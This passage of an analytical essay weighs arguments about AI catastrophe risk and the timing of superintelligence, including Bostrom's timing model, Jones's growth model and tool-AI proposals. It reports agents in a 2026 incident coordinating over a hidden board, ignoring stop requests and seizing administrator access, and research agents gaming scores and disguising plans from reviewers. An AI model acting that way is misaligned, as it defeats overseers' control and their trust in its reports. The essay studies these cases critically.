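Progress speeds up only if k is greater than 3, which means that each doubling of technology must multiply research effort by more than eight. If effort only doubles, the growth rate falls by three quarters each time technology doubles. But the estimate of 3 is for the whole American economy. Nobody has measured the figure for AI software well, and it could be much lower, which would make runaway progress far easier.

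Thorstad's argument is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is certain, but it is less damaging to Carlsmith, who never assumed one. If AI systems ran most of the economy and most of them sought power, people would be in a weak position even if no system had improved itself quickly. Slower progress mainly lowers the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step, because it gives people more time to respond after a trillion-dollar disaster and before they lose power completely.

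### Whether language models are the right kind of machine

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he was still calling them "not a viable path", according to the French magazine Alliancy. He argues that they learn mostly from text and so lack a proper model of the physical world. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If each word has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

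(1 − e)^n.

If each word independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and a 1,000-word answer has almost no chance.

The Riemann proof counts against this argument, since a proof of 17 million lines should have been hopeless at any plausible error rate. The formula fails because the errors are neither independent nor permanent. A model can notice a mistake and go back, and in mathematics a program such as Lean will detect it. LeCun's argument is stronger where nothing checks the work, as in planning a business or a war. The July agents were somewhere in between. They kept a complicated project going for days, but also broke one another's tools and ignored requests to stop.

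Even if LeCun is right about language models, that only postpones the danger, because somebody may build the better kind of machine. He left Meta to try to build it himself. He expects such machines to be controllable because their designers will give them objectives and guardrails that they cannot override. That would solve the alignment problem if it worked, but the critics' main concern is that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

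### Human mistakes and the off switch

Other critics say that human failings are the more immediate danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs their argument from interviews and opinion pieces. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and there are plenty of other reasons to do so. The critics conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

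Swoboda and colleagues accept that greater care would prevent many serious harms from AI. But people can work on both human failings and the risk of an AI takeover, and they may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If the critics trace every possible disaster to some human failing, their claim becomes trivially true and gives no guidance. Deutsch's principle that all evils come from ignorance has the same problem. People may also be unable to overcome their failings in time.

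The July incident gives the critics considerable support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or did not act on. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board. They had the affected system rebuilt, which wiped the board by accident, and then restarted the tests. Yet this carelessness did so much damage only because the agents, unlike ordinary software, could exploit it and organise 700 copies of themselves.

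A related argument is that people can always intervene. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether, if an AI system tried to wipe people out, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money, influence opinion and secure its own resources before anyone tried to turn it off.

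The July incident partly answers Schmidt. OpenAI began shutting down the agents on 19 July, after an alert led its staff to investigate, so the switch worked. But the agents, which had not been trying very hard to hide from people, had rebuilt their message board eleven days earlier, and by then they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### AI that helps to align AI

Supporters of the scarcity claim could reply that alignment may itself be held back by too little intelligence, in which case AI might supply what is missing. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so alignment is more like Alzheimer's disease, which nobody knows how to cure, than like a shortage of mosquito nets, which people already know how to make.

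An Anthropic study from August 2026 is the best evidence so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude agents work on ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model and looked at the score before trying again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

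(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A rise from 40% to 70% counts as half of the possible improvement. Each fault had several tests, and a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one of them.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 researchers who had published on these faults each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers tackled, and the agents took about six hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it was. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.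 Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The experiment matters because people will eventually need a weaker system they trust to help align a stronger system they don't trust.

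A shortage of researchers' time was holding up progress on measurable faults, and AI relieved it. But people had already built the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have nothing to improve if a new or rare fault had no test. The main obstacle may be knowing what to measure, and it is much less clear that more attempts per hour would help with that.

The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. In a few cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer and the agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the check on the agents' honesty depended on that same model being honest.

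One plan for keeping control is to use each generation of AI to check the next. The first AI must not be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal, because a schemer could sabotage everything that follows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that the plan could fail even if the first AI is honest. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. People can catch most such lapses now, but they may miss subtler ones in an argument about whether a new system is safe.

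Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers combine their evidence. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all useless, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5%. Tests designed by copies of one model are quite likely to share flaws. In most sciences, someone would later discover such an error by trying the result out, but trying out a dangerous enough system could itself cause a disaster.

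Wijk and colleagues faced the problem of trust when they investigated the attack. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, and couldn't have done the investigation in the time they had without using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but said they could not rule it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the approach is hopeless, because an AI able to solve alignment for a superintelligence would already be too dangerous to trust. Chen's results are some evidence against this, since the helpers did useful work while far too weak to take over anything. But the faults they worked on were the easy ones. The most important open question about the scarcity claim's reply is probably whether trustworthy helpers can progress to the hard ones.

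### Why expert probabilities differ so much

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the steps in his argument. Thorstad's came to 0.00002% overall and Soares's to more than 77%, nearly four million times as high.

The estimates of larger groups fall in between. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in AI risk and for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer-term events. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Prominent individuals have given higher estimates, including Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun.

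| Who, and when | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, reviewing Carlsmith | Carlsmith's scenario by 2070 | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5% (median) |
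| Carlsmith, 2022 | His own scenario by 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction caused by AI within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Soares, reviewing Carlsmith | Carlsmith's scenario by 2070 | Over 77% |

All these estimates predate the break-ins of 2026. They also measure different things, since Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people would survive. Wording alone makes a large difference. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents how likely the same outcome was if it came only from people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the figure for the broader question. An outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the respondents evidently did not have precise probabilities in mind.

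Answers also depend on who is asked. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, and Carlsmith admits that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. People who build AI may have reasons to play down the danger, though Amodei's figure is hard to reconcile with that.

The deepest disagreement seems to be about where to start. Superforecasters tend to start with how rarely predictions of doom come true and adjust from there. Soares starts with the argument about what training produces and asks what could stop it. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried people discuss the evidence for about two months. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it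 at 20%. Both medians had hardly changed. But for very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Many of the sceptics' doubts were apparently more about how soon AI would cause a disaster than about whether it could.

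## Weighing lives saved against the risk of catastrophe

Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone can still want it soon, because people also die while we wait for it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Premise 4 is that waiting for superintelligence is worse than accepting its dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate whether that is true.

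Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. Other writers compare building it to Russian roulette, in which a player risks his life for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery may kill him, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it succeeds he gains many years. He could wait for a better surgeon, but he might die before the operation.

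The calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist later. The choice between these views probably matters more than any single number in the model.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive now can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability P of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

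(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, or P < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Most expert estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are far below 97%. But that limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence cured some diseases but did not slow ageing, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

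The limit stays high even if a cure for ageing is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cure works and a 90% chance that people live another 40 years. The average remaining lifespan is then 176 years, and the limit is 77%. The arithmetic is the same if the cure is certain to work but only one person in ten ever gets it, though the other nine then take the risk without benefiting. Many children still die for lack of antibiotics, so unequal access deserves more attention than it gets in the model.

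A small chance of a very long life can therefore justify an enormous risk. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom has said that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The version of the paper on his website says it "becomes clear" that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The forum version says this "becomes plausible", which fits the evidence better.

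### How long to wait

Hardly anyone in the debate wants to rule out superintelligence for ever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. So the practical question is when to build it, and a delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to make the launch safer.

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07%. A launch today gives each person (1 − P)/m1 expected years. Now suppose everyone waits a year, and safety research lowers P by s during that time. People gain one year of ordinary life. The safer launch adds s/m1 years. But a share m0 of them die before it happens, and each of those loses (1 − P)/m1 years. Waiting pays when

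1 + s/m1 > m0(1 − P)/m1,

which, multiplied through by m1, becomes

s > m0(1 − P) − m1.

With P at 20%, the right-hand side is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points. On these assumptions, people should wait as long as a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than 1.9 points, and launch once it lowers the risk by less. The now-or-never limit is the special case where P reaches 97%. The right-hand side is then zero, so waiting is better even if research achieves nothing.

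Bostrom states the result as a waiting time. If the risk starts at p0 and shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

The two formulas agree. A risk that shrinks at rate r falls by rP a year, and setting rP equal to m0(1 − P) − m1 gives P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), which is the risk that remains at t*. As a check, suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what is left each year (r = 0.105). The risk at first falls by 2.1 percentage points a year, just above the threshold of 1.9, so the wait should be short. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8.1 months, by which time the risk is 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is again 18.6%.

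If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, then under the formula it is best to launch immediately at any risk below 69%, because waiting brings too little benefit. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful. The most important input is therefore how fast research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but nobody has measured this, so any value used is a guess.

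Part of the case for haste also comes from a simplified death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, but the 62 million people who die each year are about 0.76% of the world's population. His figure works as an average over a remaining lifetime of 40 years, but the median person is in their early thirties, and most deaths among people now alive are decades away. The lower figure is the right one for a short delay, and using it cuts the threshold at a 20% risk from 1.9 percentage points a year to about 0.5. The wait of eight months then becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less because the people waiting grow older.

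Individuals would also choose very different dates. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, that person should wait a year only if the delay lowers the risk by at least about 4 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, and would be slightly better off waiting another year even if safety research made no progress.

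Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that it favours speed. Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, and people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. On an opposing view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, so the interests of the young should come first. Bostrom replies that old people seem to disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how many would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

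### Discounting and risk aversion

The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year. Forty expected years then count as 18, and 1,400 count as 33, so the now-or-never limit drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting therefore makes people more willing to wait, unless life after the launch would be so much better that they want it sooner.

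Bostrom then adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that the added years are worth less to them than the years they already expect. He models this by valuing a lifespan of x (discounted and adjusted for quality) in proportion to x^(1 − γ), with γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling x then raises its value by only 67%, which is too little to justify a 50% chance of death.

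The table shows how the best waiting time changes as he adds each assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption added | Risk of 20%, shrinking by 10% a year | Risk of 50%, shrinking by 10% a year | Risk of 50%, shrinking by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
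| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that even with such adjustments, most delays should be modest. That is fair for the first two columns. In the last one, the recommended delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people differ, and no experiment could settle most of them.

### Safety tests and a late pause

A fixed launch date makes little sense if developers can learn more about the system before launching it. In another version of the model, developers have a system whose risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose the system's risk is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. If it passes three tests in a row, the chance that it is the riskier kind falls from 50% to about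 13%. Developers can then launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. The benefits are small, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and rather crude. However, he treats each pass as fresh evidence, which is generous to the tests because a system that recognised them and behaved well during them would pass every time, whatever its risk.

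Bostrom's most distinctive recommendation is a pause after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, but before they put it to wide use. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.) Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. He assumes that they would reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. At those rates, a 1.3-year pause would nearly halve the risk.

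If AGI were available today and carried a risk of 20% or 50%, the best choice in the model would be a pause of that length. The risk at launch would still be about 10% in the first case and 26% in the second. If AGI were five years away but developers could somehow get it sooner, with a present risk of 20%, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

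The plan to hurry first and pause later depends on the burst of progress, which he supports with an argument but no data. Experience with weaker systems gives it some support, since researchers learn more from a system they can test than from a theoretical one. But in his model all the danger comes at launch, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. If a much more capable system could escape from its tests, the pause itself would be dangerous, and there would be less reason to reach it quickly.

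Bostrom also considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. One reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason for any pause to come late.

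### Consent and what people actually want

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, has been among the harshest critics of Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he responds to it with anger, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI. He objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström admits that requiring everybody on earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history.

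The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and the patient risks only his own life, whereas a few company heads and politicians would choose for eight billion people, including children and people who have never heard of superintelligence. When a commenter made a similar point, Bostrom replied that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who should make it. That is true, but it doesn't address Häggström's demand.

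Supporters of faster development can reply that delay is also imposed on people without their consent. A dying woman who would take the gamble cannot veto a moratorium. The cases differ somewhat, because most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a launch that went wrong would kill people who were in no danger. Still, any vote on the question should take the woman's interest into account.

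Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He suggests that ordinary people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. If he is right, the model's risk aversion is far too low. Someone who weighed only their own years and refused a 1% risk of immediate death to gain 1,400 more years instead of 40 could value the 1,400 years only about 1% more than the 40.

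A few people may feel that way. It seems more likely that they don't believe the offer, or that they care about things other than their own lifespan, such as whether their children grow up and whether their country or religion survives them. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents want the young to be safe while the young want their grandparents to live. But his argument covers only people who are alive now.

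Bostrom notes in a footnote that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. A reader objected that the simple rule would then equally justify a launch that is certain to kill just under 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that an atrocity, though it is better in one way than a 97% risk of killing everybody, because the survivors could have descendants.

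Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out fairness, and that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to continue. The second point is a doubtful defence of the gamble, because a company that launched a system it believed to be that dangerous would be doing more than allowing something to happen.

Several other readers complained that death is the worst outcome in the model, when a machine, or a tyrant who controlled one, might keep people alive in misery. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which could justify launching at a higher risk of misalignment than his figures suggest. Both possibilities are hard to measure in years of life.

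### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's own 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, makes the best-known argument for putting safety far ahead of speed. On an impersonal view, every year of delay in spreading to other stars wastes an immense number of possible lives. But the resources out there will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

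In the 2026 model, by contrast, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth about six months of delay when P is 20%. The difference comes almost entirely from whether people who may never exist count. Bostrom's estimates of what is physically possible have not changed.

Häggström recalls another of Bostrom's claims, from 2013, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The calculation assumes that 10^16 people could yet live on earth, and a millionth of a percent of them is 100 million. Häggström said years ago that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally, and he now says the same of the new paper. His consistency is a point in his favour, because both results come from multiplying an enormous number by a probability. Someone who distrusts this method when it supports endless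 caution should also distrust it when it supports haste.

Nobody could really wait 10 million years, because something else would probably destroy humanity first. The timing rule can allow for that. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths hardly affect the total, since new people replace those who die. What a delay costs is the yearly chance, x, that some other catastrophe ends the human story before superintelligence can help prevent it. If a successful launch would remove that danger, waiting pays when

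s > x(1 − P).

Ord's 2020 risk estimates, excluding AI's share, imply that x is roughly 0.08% a year, or about 7% over a century. If P is 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's work removes more than about 0.06 percentage points of risk.

| | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| What a year's delay costs | 2.5% of people die first | A 0.08% chance of another catastrophe |
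| Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting | 1.9 points | 0.06 points |
| Best wait, if the risk shrinks by 10% a year | 8 months | 31 years |
| Risk at launch | 18.6% | 0.7% |

The person-affecting view has serious defenders. It can seem perverse to let real people die for the sake of people who may never be born and who wouldn't miss anything if they weren't. But in its strict form, the view implies that human extinction is bad only because it harms those alive at the time, and few people accept that. Bostrom doesn't fully endorse the view. He told a commenter that it might be one of several moral theories that share the decision in a "moral parliament". He had planned a matching analysis from the impersonal perspective, but put it off to future work that, he wrote, "might never get done".

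Under the model's assumptions, even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait and a much safer launch. One reader suggested asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the future. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, they would wait nearly eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6.4% instead of 18.6%.

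### Jones's model of growth and risk

Charles Jones, the economist who argued that production has weak links, reaches more cautious results by counting gains in income but not longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

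The decision depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. Judging by what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, Jones puts a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of losing life, which is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so society should start running the AI. As people grow richer, though, life becomes more valuable compared with additional goods, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

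How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists describe with a curvature number. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Chance that everyone dies |
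|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

Economists disagree about the curvature, but many estimates lie between 1 and 2, which covers most of the range between a one-in-three chance of extinction and a one-in-23 chance. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature, because the expected loss would be 12% while the gain would still be 10%.

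In these results, wealth adds little to the case for taking large risks, because extra goods matter less to people who are already comfortable. Jones then lets AI improve health as well. If it halves the death rate, the one-off risk worth taking rises from a few per cent to roughly 25–30%, even with a curvature of 2 or 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do, and life is also what the gamble puts at stake. Bostrom assumes much longer lives, which raises the limit further. Economic growth alone would justify a small risk at most, so the case for speed depends on large medical gains, and much of the work needed to achieve them consists of trials and distribution, which intelligence speeds up only in part.

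### The dangers of waiting

Some people want superintelligence soon because they fear other disasters more. Bostrom says an aligned system could help prevent wars, counter engineered diseases and advise governments on decisions that affect the whole world. Aaronson made this kind of argument for going ahead.

On the person-affecting view, this consideration adds little, because ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, far exceed the 0.08% that Ord's figures imply for other existential catastrophes. It matters far more on the impersonal view, where it is the only reason not to delay. Even if the yearly risk from other causes were 0.5%, about six times Ord's figure, the best wait in the example would still be 14 years, down from 31. An immediate launch at a 20% risk would be justified only if the yearly risk from other causes exceeded 2.5%, and few people who study those risks believe it is that high.

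The risk might not stay constant, however. AI systems too weak to prevent a pandemic could still help somebody start one, and Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will more likely rise than fall. In his model, if AGI is already available and carries a 20% risk, a death rate that doubles at that point shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a broader argument for speed. He modelled a period in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety, and found that faster growth could improve their odds of survival by shortening that period. His argument is for growth in general, so it supports the case for superintelligence only if superintelligence is not itself the main danger of the period.

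A pause could also raise the risk it was meant to lower. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Development could move to military laboratories or to countries that care less about safety. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while companies held back from using them, causing a sudden jump in progress when the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce the pause. A temporary halt could become permanent if each generation of leaders was young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade. The first two effects would reduce s in the timing rule and might make it negative, in which case even a person who cared only about future generations would have no reason to wait.

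Most of these are dangers of a badly designed pause, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

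## Whether the remedy has to be superintelligence, and how fast

Some fields need more intelligence than they have, as dementia research does and work on the Riemann hypothesis did. That doesn't mean anyone has to build a system that outdoes the best humans at nearly everything. There are other ways to get more intelligence, and most are less dangerous, though some are slow.

### Other supplies of intelligence

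One way is to waste less of the intelligence people already have. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked American patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families in the poorer half. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of the gap. They calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. If research productivity halves every 13 years, as Bloom and his colleagues estimated, a fourfold rise would keep growth steady for about 26 years. That figure is an upper limit, and children who get better schooling today won't patent anything for two decades.

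Raising people's intelligence directly has worked at least once. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) estimated that after American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924, IQ rose by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. The expected gains from genetic methods are smaller for now. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that parents who used the genetic scores of the time to pick the best of ten embryos would raise their child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Yudkowsky still favours enhancing people over building smarter machines, because he thinks solving the alignment problem requires smarter researchers.

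Present-day AI models are much quicker to deploy. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, reported a study of about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o, already an ageing model, that warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, though their patients were not clearly more likely to recover. If the problem is too few good doctors, AI that is not superintelligent can already help a little.

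Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, can beat every human at one task without being able to do much else. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, forecasts the weather ten days ahead in under a minute. In 2023 it beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Neither system makes plans, so neither has a reason to resist being switched off.

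### Aguirre's tools and Suleyman's "humanist" superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, builds his case in *Keep the Future Human* on this difference. He separates autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous and fairly intelligent, but it can only drive. A chatbot that waits for questions is general and intelligent but not very autonomous. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these as tools. A system very strong in all three properties can replace people instead of helping them, and he doubts anyone could control it.

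He would therefore stop companies from combining all three properties at a high level, and rely on tools for most of what people hope to get from AI, including new medicines and better teaching. His proposals include strict legal liability for developers who combine them, and a cap on the computing used to train any one model, for example 10^27 arithmetic operations. AlphaFold 2 needed a few times 10^21 operations by outside estimates, so developers could use over 100,000 times as much computing on its successors and stay under the cap.

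Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, keeps the word "superintelligence" but wants something closer to Aguirre's tools. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes systems that work on particular problems within set limits and have little autonomy. Medicine is his main example. In a Microsoft test on 304 difficult published cases, an AI system reached the right diagnosis 85% of the time, compared with 20% for a group of experienced doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the gap in ordinary practice is surely smaller.

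Suleyman's other statements fit this modest programme less well. According to *AI’s superintelligence gamble* in Faster, Please!, he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. A machine that could do the work of lawyers, accountants and marketing staff would hardly be narrow.

### Whether tools are strong enough, and stay tools

Narrow tools may be too weak for the hardest problems, many of which lack the kind of data AlphaFold learned from. A researcher working on Alzheimer's disease may have to combine genetics, chemistry and statistics, and notice when they are asking the wrong question. Recent work in mathematics supports this view. In 2024 Google DeepMind's best system for competition problems was AlphaProof, a specialised one. Two years later a general model, Claude, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a mathematician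 directed that work, so the proof is also evidence of how far people can get with a very capable system while staying in charge of it.

The line between narrow and general AI can also blur. Microsoft's diagnostic system got its best result by coordinating several copies of o3, a general model from OpenAI. A rule that allowed medical tools but banned new general models would have allowed this system only because o3 already existed.

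People may also turn AI tools into agents. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which fed the model's answers back to it so that it would pursue a goal by itself. It worked badly, but companies have since put great effort into better versions. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an agent is faster and cheaper than a tool that waits for a person to approve each step, so a firm that insists on tools will tend to lose customers to one that doesn't. Aguirre could answer that this is why he wants liability and caps on computing instead of relying on restraint. But a cap on computing limits how capable a model becomes and does little to control how much autonomy its users give it.

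Narrow AI tools can still be misused. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-design program had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours after they rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Using narrow tools reduces the danger of losing control of AI much more than it reduces the danger from malicious people.

The tool approach looks strong enough to relieve the scarcity of doctors and tutors that Ng describes, and to advance a good deal of science. It is much less certain that tools would produce a cure for ageing, which supplies most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculations. Nobody has tried very hard to find out, because most investment goes to general models.

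### The case for going ahead now

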